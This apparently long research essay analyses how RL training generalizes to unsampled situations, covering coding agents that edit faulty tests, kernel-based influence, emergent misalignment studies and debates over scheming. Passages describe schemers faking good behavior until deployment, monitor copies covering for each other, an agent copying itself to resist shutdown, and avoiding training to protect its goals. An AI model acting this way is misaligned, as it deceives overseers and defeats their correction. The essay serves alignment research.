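Suppose developers test a reward function in a pilot run of 100,000 attempts and see no exploit. If p, the chance that the agent tries the exploit on a given attempt, is one in a million, they had about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. If they then scale up to ten million attempts, the agent is practically certain to try it. The coverage argument can therefore hold for a small run and fail for a large one with the same tasks and the same reward function. A clean record also gives limited assurance about later use. After a million attempts without an exploit, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about three in a million, which could still mean 3,000 exploits in a billion uses.

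Sampling the exploit once does not make it common, though. With step size η, one sampled exploit raises z by about ηD. If ηD is 0.1, this multiplies the odds of another exploit by about 1.1, so one in a million becomes 1.1 in a million. While p is small, 1/p falls by about ηD per attempt on average. Going from one in a million to one in 100,000 then takes around nine million attempts, but the next tenfold increase takes 900,000 and the one after that 90,000. An exploit could therefore go unnoticed for most of a training run and become common near the end.

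Real training is messier, but it does show plateaus of this kind. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for producing one particular line from a film, with no credit for coming close. A model that already produced the line about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably, after 40 training steps with little progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it, and neither did models whose probability of producing the line had first been pushed close to zero. Even at 0.5 percent, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success, so the smaller model's failure probably has more to do with the length of the run and how little a few successes change a model than with any fixed threshold.

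When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit, scoring outputs by how few insertions, deletions and substitutions separated them from the target line, reinforcement learning could teach the line even to models that had practically no chance of producing it at the start. Developers also give partial credit when they reward a coding agent for the fraction of tests it passes. The agent might write one expected answer into its program, earn a little more reward, and continue from there, without having to stumble on the complete exploit.

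But the partial credit must not itself depend on success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, had a small language model look for paths through a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. It never found a correct path, even after training with each of four methods. One method scored each step by how much it improved the chance of success, but since no attempt succeeded, every step scored zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of graphs with five arms of five nodes, the model eventually solved the large graphs as well. Graphs with only two arms, or with arms of only two nodes, didn't help, because the model could solve them by shortcuts that fail on the large ones. So training on other tasks can raise the probability of an untried action, and an estimate of p from the start of a run may be far too low by the end.

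The starting value of p depends mostly on pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence that the same reinforcement learning objective produces different results depending on which behaviors pre-training made available. A model trained on a lot of code has probably encountered many examples of people skipping or loosening a failing test, so one in a million may be far too low a guess for a coding agent.

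### Rare safe actions need the same luck

The two-action calculation applies whether or not the higher-reward action is an exploit. Suppose the developers give the agent an impossible task and have a careful reviewer award 1 for admitting failure and 0 for anything else. If the agent admits failure with probability s, the gradient on its preference for doing so is s(1 − s). If s is one in a million, a run with 100,000 attempts at such tasks will most likely contain no admission for the reviewer to reward. The agent would then learn nothing about honesty from these tasks, even though they are in the training set and the reward is correct.

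Researchers have studied this problem mostly for correct answers, and they use the word "coverage" for it in a slightly different sense. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model π̂ relative to a reference distribution π of responses as

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the reference distribution. Cov_N is the share of these responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference, so a low value means good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about N responses and keeps the best. *TailSFT* (2026) applies the same measure to the starting point of reinforcement learning, with N as the sampling budget. If expert programmers would report the fault in half of all impossible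 tasks and the agent does so once in a million, the ratio is 500,000, so a budget of a thousand attempts per task is far too small.

A rare safe action can even lose ground while the agent's rewards improve. Suppose the grader accepts either a working program or an honest report that the agent could not write one. On some difficult task, 49 percent of attempts succeed with a program, 1 percent are honest reports, and the remaining half earn nothing. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability that a group of N attempts produces an update but contains none of the rare rewarded responses. If μ is the probability of any rewarded response and τ that of the rare kind, it is

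(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this comes to 49 percent for groups of two, 92 percent for groups of eight, 72 percent for groups of 32 and 0.6 percent for groups of 512. Very small groups often produce no update because all the rewards are the same, while very large ones usually include a report. At sizes in between, most updates strengthen only the working programs. The probabilities must add up to one, so the reports tend to become rarer, even though the grader would have accepted every one. Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but with intermediate groups it became concentrated on a small subset of them. *BroRL* (2025) likewise finds that more attempts per prompt reduce the harm from unsampled actions.

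The same applies to a rare exploit that earns no more reward than the common behavior. But developers can demonstrate a safe action, which they would not do for an exploit. When Clay and colleagues trained their models on examples of the target line before reinforcement learning, the models then picked it up quickly. Examples of honest reports could raise s in the same way, provided the developers know which safe action is missing.

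### The model helps choose its own training data

So far f has been a fixed number, but it depends on the policy, because an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets. Suppose the agent opens the folder with the tests in one task out of a hundred, looks for a way to change them in one out of a hundred of those cases, and makes the change in one out of a hundred of those. It then edits the tests in one task in a million. Suppose ordinary tasks then reward the agent for reading the tests before it starts, which is a good habit, and it comes to open the folder half the time. If the other two rates stay the same, it is now fifty times as likely to edit the tests, even though nobody has rewarded an edit.

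Conversely, the agent might learn early on never to open the test folder, perhaps because doing so took time and earned nothing. From then on it gets no updates on what to do inside the folder, so training neither strengthens a disposition to report a faulty test there nor corrects a disposition to edit it. Turner compares this to a person who likes candy and has sworn off dentists, and so never learns from visiting one. He uses the example against Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, which assumes unlimited data. It is unclear what unlimited data would be for an agent whose policy determines which data it collects.

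Developers can mistake avoidance for good behavior. If they see no edited tests in a million tasks, they may conclude that the agent respects tests, when it has only learned to stay out of the folder that holds them. If a user then pastes a faulty test into the conversation and asks the agent to get it to pass, that habit doesn't apply, and what the agent does depends on a disposition that training didn't change.

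A sufficiently capable model might also avoid a situation on purpose to keep training from changing its goals, as Byrnes suggested. Turner imagines an agent that values raspberries and avoids a blueberry, despite its higher reward, so that it doesn't come to value blueberries. One commenter thought this implausible, because a system that plans well enough to foresee the update would also foresee the reward and pursue it. Whether it would do so presumably depends on whether its plans serve reward or something else it has learned to value. Deliberate avoidance would protect the model's existing values, whether that means good values under a flawed reward or bad values under a correct one. It would also have to be extremely consistent. To have a 90 percent chance of never trying the action in ten million opportunities, the model would need to keep the probability of trying it at about one in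 100 million per opportunity.

### Missing from the dataset or without reason to occur

In some situations, f really is zero throughout training. A commenter on *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* described two extremes among these. Inputs "out of the generator" have no coherent reason to occur in our universe, and only random sampling or a deliberate search would find them. The commenter's example is a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes a person into enjoying kicking puppies. Inputs "out of the dataset" are missing from the training data, but the data strongly implies that they exist or could easily come about. Examples are a video series that teaches knitting, or the pictures of avocado-shaped chairs that the image generator DALL-E could draw without having seen any.

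The commenter wanted a reward function to stay correct on inputs like the knitting example, because an agent learning in the real world will keep meeting new ones that the designers must grade. If the agent hides a diamond from the evaluation system and so gets no reward for being near it, the commenter argued, the reward function teaches it the wrong thing. Turner disagreed and asked why. The commenter suggested that many natural concepts lie close together, so a few mistakes, such as rewarding the agent for cubic zirconia, could shift it from the intended concept to a neighboring one. Turner was not convinced that a more robust reward function was the natural remedy.

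Whoever is right about the remedy, inputs that could occur but are missing from the dataset matter more for safety in ordinary use than inputs that have no reason to occur. Suppose a certain kind of faulty project makes up one in ten million of the tasks that people bring to coding agents. A training run with a million realistic tasks has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, but a billion uses will contain about a hundred, so the agent's behavior in those projects will affect real users. A terrible response to an input with no reason to occur may never cause harm, and Turner's case against robust grading is most persuasive for inputs like that.

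Whether an input has a reason to occur depends on what produces the inputs, so it is not always obvious. A string of nonsense characters that makes a model ignore its instructions would almost never come up by chance, but it has a reason to occur once someone runs a program to search for such strings and publishes the results. Developers run similar searches for adversarial training, in which they train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. An agent that can run code and look for unusual ways to finish a task also produces inputs, since every change it makes to the files becomes part of the next situation it faces. When a model faces determined attackers or can search extensively itself, fewer inputs can safely be treated as having no reason to occur.

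## How training on one situation changes behavior in another

An update on one situation can change behavior in another, which we call influence. For example, an update on a small Python project changes, to some degree, what our coding agent would do in a large Rust one. People often sum up the premise that the coverage and symmetry arguments share by saying that gradients exert no pressure in unsampled situations. This is true if "pressure" means selection pressure, but false if it includes influence.

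Turner's own account allows for both. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, he compares loss to a chisel and adds that "Each gradient changes the generalization properties." He reports that Shah calls this picture the "quantum mechanics" of deep learning because it is more accurate, but harder to reason about, than the "Newtonian mechanics" picture of training as a search for high reward.

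A policy stored as a lookup table would be subject to selection but not to influence. The table has a separate entry for each situation, such as the probability of reporting a faulty test, and updating the entry for small Python projects leaves the others unchanged. If every entry starts at one half, the agent will still have a one-half chance of reporting a faulty test in its first large Rust project, however long it has trained on Python. The coverage and symmetry arguments would be complete for such an agent. It would also be useless in new projects, which a network can handle because an update from one situation also changes its behavior in others.

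### The kernel formula

Let f(x) be a number that the network computes in situation x, such as its preference for reporting a fault over editing the test. A gradient step on x changes the parameters by −η · ∂L/∂f(x) · ∇f(x). Here L is the loss, η is the step size as before, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of f(x) with respect to the parameters. To find the effect on another situation x′, we multiply each parameter's change by its effect on f(x′) and add up the results:

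Δf(x′) ≈ −η · K(x′, x) · ∂L/∂f(x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

K(x′, x) is large when the outputs in the two situations depend on the same parameters in the same way. It is zero when they depend on separate parameters, as in a lookup table, and negative when a step that raises one output lowers the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced K under that name. In the paper's setup, the cost depends only on the network's outputs at the data points, so its derivative with respect to the outputs is defined only there. The kernel determines how training on those points changes the outputs at every other input.

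If one round of training covers many situations, their effects add up. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, separates the total into two parts. Writing g(x) for ∂L/∂f(x), we get

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · [ K(x′, x′) g(x′) + Σ K(x′, x) g(x) ]

where the sum runs over the sampled situations other than x′. The first term depends on how the network did in x′ itself, and it shrinks to zero as the output there approaches its target. An unsampled situation has no such term, only the sum, and nothing in the sum depends on whether the output at x′ is any good.

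For a language model, f becomes a list of scores, one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and K becomes a matrix. Tomihari (2026) derives the reinforcement learning version in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. To first order, the change in the model's probabilities after any prompt is a sum with one term for each response sampled in training. Each term is multiplied by the response's reward and by a kernel that links the response to the prompt.

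One part of that kernel depends on how similar the model's features are between samples, where a sample's features are the vector the model computes just before it scores the next token. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between the features of distinct samples (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). It averaged 0.606 in the language model Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. He also proves that if the inner products of these features are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token's score more than any other token's, whatever the context. Rewarding the agent for a command that edits a test would then push it slightly toward the same tokens after unrelated prompts. The rest of the kernel can distinguish between contexts and may cancel the push, but these figures make it unlikely that an update on one task leaves behavior on the others exactly as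 it was.

The formula holds only for small steps, since its error grows with the square of the step size, and it leaves out the momentum that common optimizers carry over from earlier steps. A more serious limitation is that K changes with the parameters as a real network trains, although Jacot and colleagues prove that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width. So one can't predict the finished model's behavior from K computed at the start of a long run.

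A weaker assumption may be enough for rough predictions. Ren's thesis assumes only that the ranking of other situations by how much an update affects them stays fairly stable. When Ren trained a network on handwritten digits for 1,000 passes through the data, the ranking settled after about the first 30, although the overall size of the kernel kept changing. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the analysis to language models, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits them with confirming the weaker assumption there.

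### Three situations and one update

A linear score lets us calculate exactly how training on one situation changes behavior in another. Suppose the agent describes each situation with three features, each 0 or 1: whether a test is faulty, whether the project is in Python, and whether someone has asked the agent to shut down. It multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. All three weights start at zero. The agent leans toward safe behavior when the score is positive and toward an exploit when it is negative.

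Situation A is a Python project with a faulty test and has features (1, 1, 0). Situation B is a Rust project with a faulty test (1, 0, 0), and situation C is a request to shut down (0, 0, 1). Training samples only A, with a target score of 1, a loss of ½(score − 1)², and η = 0.5.

At the start, the score in A is 0, so the derivative of the loss is −1. The update adds 0.5 × (1, 1, 0) to the weights, which become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The kernel formula gives the same result. K is 2 between A and itself, 1 between B and A, and 0 between C and A, and half of each is the change in score. Now suppose that a flawed reward favors the exploit in A instead, so that the target there is −1. Every sign reverses:

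| Situation | Features | In training? | Score after a safe lesson in A | Score after a rewarded exploit in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Python, faulty test | (1, 1, 0) | yes | 1 | −1 |
| B: Rust, faulty test | (1, 0, 0) | no | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C: shutdown request | (0, 0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 |

The loss in A is now zero, so more training on A would change nothing. The score in B stays at 0.5 after training on the safe behavior, although the designers would want 1 there too. It stays at −0.5 after training that rewards the exploit, although the designers would object strongly if they saw it. Training on A affects behavior in B but doesn't correct either error, because B is never sampled. This is generally true of unsampled situations. The exploit carries over to B exactly as far as the safe behavior did, and neither carries over to C.

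Training on B as well, with a target of 1, shows what correction would add. The first update on B raises its score to 0.75 but also raises A's to 1.25, so A now needs correcting too. If the updates keep alternating, the weights approach (1, 0, 0) and both scores approach 1. Training on A alone had given equal weight to the faulty test and the Python code, because nothing in A distinguishes them. This causes a mistake in a fourth situation, a Python project whose tests are all correct, with features (0, 1, 0). The agent trained only on A scores 0.5 there and leans toward reporting a fault that doesn't exist. Once training includes B, that score goes to zero.

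Language models have a similar problem, called over-refusal, when they refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tries to reduce over-refusal, and uses the kernel formula to describe how training on one prompt affects the response to another. It applies the formula only to the first token of the response, because the calculation is much more complex for whole responses.

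Good and bad lessons carry over exactly equally in the table because I put both on a single scale, with safe behavior at one end and the exploit at the other. A real network can compute the two behaviors from partly different parameters, and then each has its own kernel values. Under the formula, one can then carry over further than the other, but no term favors a lesson for being good.

### What correction does in real networks

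A small experiment in Ren's thesis shows that training on a correctly labeled image can make a network's predictions worse on a similar one. Ren took one large training step on an image of a handwritten 4, with the right label, and looked at the network's predictions for other images. The predictions for a 0 hardly changed, but for a 9 the network assigned a higher probability to 4. In an ordinary training run, updates on 9s counteract this effect and the confusion fades as training converges, but nothing would counteract it if the training set had no 9s.

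Another of Ren's experiments separates the two terms of the formula over time. He trained a small network to sort points into three classes and tracked its predictions for a few of them, including one that resembled one class but was labeled as another. At first, the network's prediction for this point moved toward the right class, because many similar points with correct labels pulled it there. As the network learned those points, their derivatives shrank and their pull weakened. The point's own wrong label then had the stronger effect, and the prediction turned toward the wrong class.

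This case favors the coverage argument. If Ren had left out the mislabeled point, training on its neighbors would presumably have moved the prediction to the right class and kept it there. Likewise, if developers screen out a wrongly graded task, training on similar tasks that are graded correctly may produce good behavior on it. But the benefit depends on those similar tasks being graded correctly. If most of them reward an exploit, leaving out a correctly graded task removes the only training signal against the exploit.

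Influence alone can also be enough to produce correct behavior. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the training data never included. At first the models drew something close to one of the three classes they knew. Which one depended on whether color or size made the bigger difference to the training images. With further training, the models quite suddenly began to learn to draw small blue circles. The training set, which resembles our table of eight situations with one corner missing, allowed more than one answer for that corner. Every update came from the other three classes, yet the models' behavior in the missing one went from wrong to right. When training stops can therefore affect behavior even in a situation that training never samples.

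### Predicting carry-over in language models

If influence decides what happens in unsampled situations, it would help to predict which of them a given piece of training will affect. Similarity of meaning is an intuitive but unreliable guide. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned networks on individual samples and measured how their other outputs changed. Both simple image networks and a language model violated natural expectations, such as that the effect would weaken as the meaning became more distant and would respect logical consistency.

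More recent work looks at the model's internals instead. Most of it studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can tell before training which questions it will affect. They recorded each model's internal activations on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far these were from the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning the models, they had another language model score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

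Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance grows. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training. The pattern didn't appear consistently when Li and colleagues simply instructed the models to be evil.

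Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well one can predict a particular answer, because they averaged scores over groups of up to twenty prompts at similar distances and reported the result from the layer of the network that worked best. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest result for individual questions. It used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned two Qwen models' answers would be afterwards, on 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 everyday ones. On questions not used to fit the predictor, the predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions, as one would expect if what the models learned from the training prompts also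 affected their answers to the test prompts.

Distance from the training data is a poor predictor of how very small changes to a question affect the answers. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly affects its meaning. The average harmfulness of the answers varied by 50 to 75 points depending on the tokens, and distance had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction fitted to the finished model's harmfulness scores predicted them moderately well, but it is only available after training. Activations may therefore indicate to a developer which kinds of project are at risk after a model has learned bad behavior, but the model can still behave very differently on two nearly identical projects.

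How much a behavior carries over also depends on which features the two situations share. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compares training sets with the same content in two formats, requests for advice and programming exercises. The programming format produced on average 52.5 percent less misalignment on the usual test questions, which are not about programming. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the task (such as tutoring or giving criticism) separately from the subject matter. Misalignment remained substantial when only the subject changed, but it dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. If coding agents behave the same way, a habit of editing tests in Python would carry over to Rust more readily than to reviewing someone else's Python.

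*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies the kernel idea most directly, by comparing gradients. It uses 6,000 examples of insecure code, 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and harmful answers that models trained on the insecure code gave to questions unrelated to programming. For each code example, it measures how closely the gradient in the fine-tuned model matches the gradients of those answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one matches more closely 86.5 percent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 percent of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would give 50 percent. The Qwen result is weak, and both figures come from models that had already become misaligned, so they help explain the carry-over from code to other questions but do not forecast it.

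Their second experiment is better evidence, because they changed the training data and looked at the effect. Tulu 3 is a public collection of 939,343 examples for training language models to follow instructions. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 percent whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses, and trained models from three families on the rest. They then tested the models with an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. Removing the examples reduced the attack's success by up to 22 percent, and reduced it more than filtering by a language model that read the examples. Much of what they removed would look harmless to a reviewer checking for bad behavior, including arithmetic problems told as stories and records of tools that failed to run.

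Computing such a match, however, requires an example of the behavior. Developers who can write down a large Rust project and the exploit they fear can measure how strongly their training data pushes toward that exploit, but they could usually add the project to the training data too. A single internal direction common to all misaligned behavior would be more useful, because developers could monitor it without listing situations. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues tested this on more varied data and found that, in the language model Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned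 answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28 percent.

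## Whether exploits and safe behavior stand on equal terms

The training score treats exploits and safe behavior alike in unsampled situations, and the kernel formula has no term that makes good behavior generalize further than bad. But editing a test and reporting a faulty one are different actions, and some difference between them could raise or lower g, the probability that a trained agent takes an exploit in an unsampled situation that offers one. Alignment researchers have proposed several such differences, some of which would raise g and others lower it.

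### Skill and default behavior

One reason for optimism is that exploits take skill. To get past a faulty test by editing it, our coding agent has to find the test file, locate the right line, change the number and leave everything else working. Suppose this takes five steps, and an agent with no tendency to take them has a 1/10 chance of getting each one right. It will complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts, so exploits should be rare wherever training has not selected for them.

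This estimate suits an untrained network better than a capable agent. Ordinary programming tasks teach an agent to find files and change lines, even if it never edits a test during training. If those tasks have raised its chance of completing each of the five steps to 90 percent, an agent that sets out to edit the test will succeed 59 percent of the time.

An honest report also takes skill. The agent has to run the tests, read the specification, notice that it requires 5 where the test checks for 6, rule out a mistake of its own, and then report the discrepancy even though it could easily get a passing result. Editing the test competently requires most of the same steps. The two behaviors differ mainly in the last step, so the difficulty of the earlier ones is little help in predicting which to expect.

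The argument from skill works better for inaction. An agent that does nothing doesn't edit any tests, so if inaction is safe and the agent tends toward it, we have some reason for optimism. But developers train agents to finish tasks, and a trained agent rarely does nothing by default.

Corrigibility requires specific actions in some cases and only inaction in others. If an operator ends the process, the agent accepts shutdown by not interfering, whereas resisting would require something elaborate, such as copying itself to another machine. But if the operator sends a message asking it to stop, the agent has to break off a half-finished job, end the programs it started and report accurately what it changed. Doing so goes against a habit of finishing jobs that training has reinforced thousands of times.

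Researchers could put agents of different ability in unsampled situations where they can stop, report or exploit, and count how often they do each. If exploits are rare only because agents lack the skill, more capable agents will exploit more often.

### One failure in 300,000 situations

A pessimist can grant that exploits are rare and still worry, because safety may have to hold in every high-stakes situation, while a single exploit may be enough for a disaster. Suppose an agent fails in one of every 100,000 such situations and meets 300,000 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

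1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

To bring this down to 5 percent, developers would need a failure rate of about one in six million. The argument shows how small g has to be, but it doesn't change g, because it doesn't make an exploit more likely in any given situation.

The failures are probably not independent, since every copy of the agent has the same parameters and many situations resemble each other. Suppose the 300,000 situations fall into 300 groups of 1,000, and the agent always behaves the same way throughout a group. Each group then has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, and the chance of any failure drops to about 0.3 percent. The expected number of failures is still three, because a group that goes wrong produces 1,000 failures.

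The groups could be very large. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what might motivate misaligned models, suggests that training may favor a single goal that applies in all contexts, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more circumstances than narrow ones. A model with such a goal might behave safely in nearly every situation or in almost none.

Correlated failures are especially bad when one copy of a model checks another. Suppose a second copy monitors our agent for edited tests and misses one edit in 100,000. If its misses are independent of the agent's failures, an edit gets through about once in ten billion situations. If it misses exactly the edits that the agent makes, the check is useless. According to Redwood Research, whether the failures coincide depends on the model's goals. A model that pursues only its own reward in the current episode has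 little reason to cover for another copy, at least while developers can still recognize the misconduct. It has more reason to do so if both copies share long-term plans.

A model with bad aims also has to succeed every time, because one slip in a test may expose it. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers offer a model real control over its own training process in an isolated container and tell it the truth about the offer. A model that only wants reward now should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if this means the developers won't deploy it. But the model may not believe them, and one that mainly wants to be deployed would decline. Developers under competitive pressure may also use a model that has failed such a test, or train it until the warning signs disappear.

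The argument therefore favors pessimism about rare, irreversible failures. It matters much less for an edited test that a user notices and restores the next day. Applying it requires knowing how failures cluster, which developers can estimate by testing many variants of each situation.

### Counting goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether a model might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. A schemer and a sincere model can act alike in every sampled situation, and so receive the same training score.

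Carlsmith's counting argument is that, other things equal, training is nevertheless more likely to produce a schemer, because more of the goals that lead to high reward are schemers' goals. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode of training. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting gold coins in that episode, pursuing something that closely tracks this, or getting reward. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. If good behavior in training helps it gain power later, almost any of these goals will lead it to collect the coins.

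In this strict form, the argument gives equal weight to every goal, just as we earlier gave equal weight to every policy that fit the training data. Carlsmith has doubts about it himself. He compares it to predicting where Bob ate by counting the nearby restaurants of each kind. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have eaten Mexican.

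He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large numerical advantage. In his made-up example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in play, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But this works only if something makes training prefer the sincere model, and the reward can't do that if both models earn exactly the same reward.

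Carlsmith looks for the missing difference in how much computation and storage each model needs. A schemer has to work out that good behavior serves its plans and keep checking for a chance to defect. This leaves less computation for the task, so it may earn slightly less reward. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, which might take fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning has the larger effect, since schemers and sincere models both need detailed concepts of honesty and reward anyway. He thinks both effects may be too small to matter, though.

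He finds a looser version, the "hazy counting argument", persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a strong reason to rule it out. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learned to solve new problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. The fraction of them that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute.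 If these functions were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems.

Networks can represent the bad functions, even though ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which was right 98.5 percent of the time on new data.

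Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favor one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. In this puzzle, we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) and ask how likely it is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle, the answer is 1/4. The question has no single answer until we specify how the chord is chosen.

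The essay uses the paradox against confident predictions, both optimistic and pessimistic. A reader objected in the comments that we don't need to know the right way of listing goals, because friendly goals make up a tiny share under almost any of them. The reply was that this is also a counting argument, but one that counts ways of listing goals instead of the goals themselves. The reply also drew a comparison with biology, where very few of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but a selection process that produces legs is not hard to find. We don't know whether the same is true of a process that produces safe AI systems.

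A better defense is to weight policies by their simplicity instead of equally. Evan Hubinger and others argued for this in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, since more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, so the comparison with overfitting no longer refutes the argument. But one participant asked what counting contributes once simplicity determines the prediction. The weighted argument needs evidence that schemers are simpler for networks than sincere models are, and the number of possible long-term goals isn't such evidence.

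Belrose and Pope think that the actual inductive biases of networks count against scheming. One such bias is toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little. A schemer has to switch from cooperation to defiance when subtle cues indicate that it could succeed, and this bias should make networks less likely to learn such a switch.

But honest behavior can also require a sharp switch. A faulty test may differ from a correct one by a single digit, and the agent has to report the faulty one instead of making it pass. If training sampled only correct tests, a preference for smooth functions would favor treating the faulty test like the others. The preference would also carry over bad lessons from similar situations as readily as good ones.

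Some of the disagreement is about whether models have countable goals at all. Belrose and Pope hold that a goal is just a way of describing a pattern of behavior. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. In a world where small black dots are usually flies, evolution can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise inner goal for evolution to get right, and that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

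This may resolve Fodor's puzzle, but we still don't know what the frog will do about a black dot that is not a fly if it has never met one. The coding agent may also face situations that training never sampled, and it will do something in them whether or not we say it has a goal. Belrose and Pope describe it as an open question which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations, yet they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, so an estimate that low has to rest on what we know about inductive biases, which they discuss only briefly.

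The order in which a model learns things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a model that has come to want round gold things, although its developers reward only gold coins. The model now understands that it is in training. Gradient descent could improve its reward by changing its goal to gold coins, or by making it want round gold things over all time, so that it collects coins now to gain power later. The first change seems small, because earlier training had already moved the model most of the way there. But there are many possible schemer-like goals, and one of them might be even closer. One objection is that each small step toward scheming has to improve the reward by itself, and half-developed scheming may bring no benefit. Carlsmith considers this objection relatively strong but not decisive.

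So the number of possible goals is no reason for either optimism or pessimism. Researchers would learn more by training many copies of a model that differ only in their random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did with image classifiers. They could then test the copies in situations that were left out of training and offer an exploit, to see which of the policies that perform equally well in training turn up.

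### Fitness-seekers and unused circuitry

Models other than schemers could also match a sincere one in training. Redwood Research calls models "fitness-seekers" if they want high reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. One kind wants the highest reward for the whole episode. Another wants the highest return on each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it. These two behave identically when the reward comes only at the end of the episode, as it usually does in language-model training. A third kind wants above all to influence what the AI does once it is in use, and will give up reward for that if necessary.

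Suppose training has rewarded our agent for editing tests. A fitness-seeker edits a test to get the reward, while a schemer does so because high reward helps it reach deployment, where it can pursue its real aims. The agent could also be what Redwood Research calls a kludge, a collection of narrower motives, such as an urge to change any failing test, that together produce the same behavior. All three get the same score, so other properties must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research calls these properties "implicit priors", which roughly means inductive biases.

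The essay suggests one such prior that would favor fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs extra computation to seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal and to stop when something else would serve the goal better. If the model never needs to stop during training, the circuitry for stopping might atrophy. The model would then keep seeking reward but lose its original reason for doing so.

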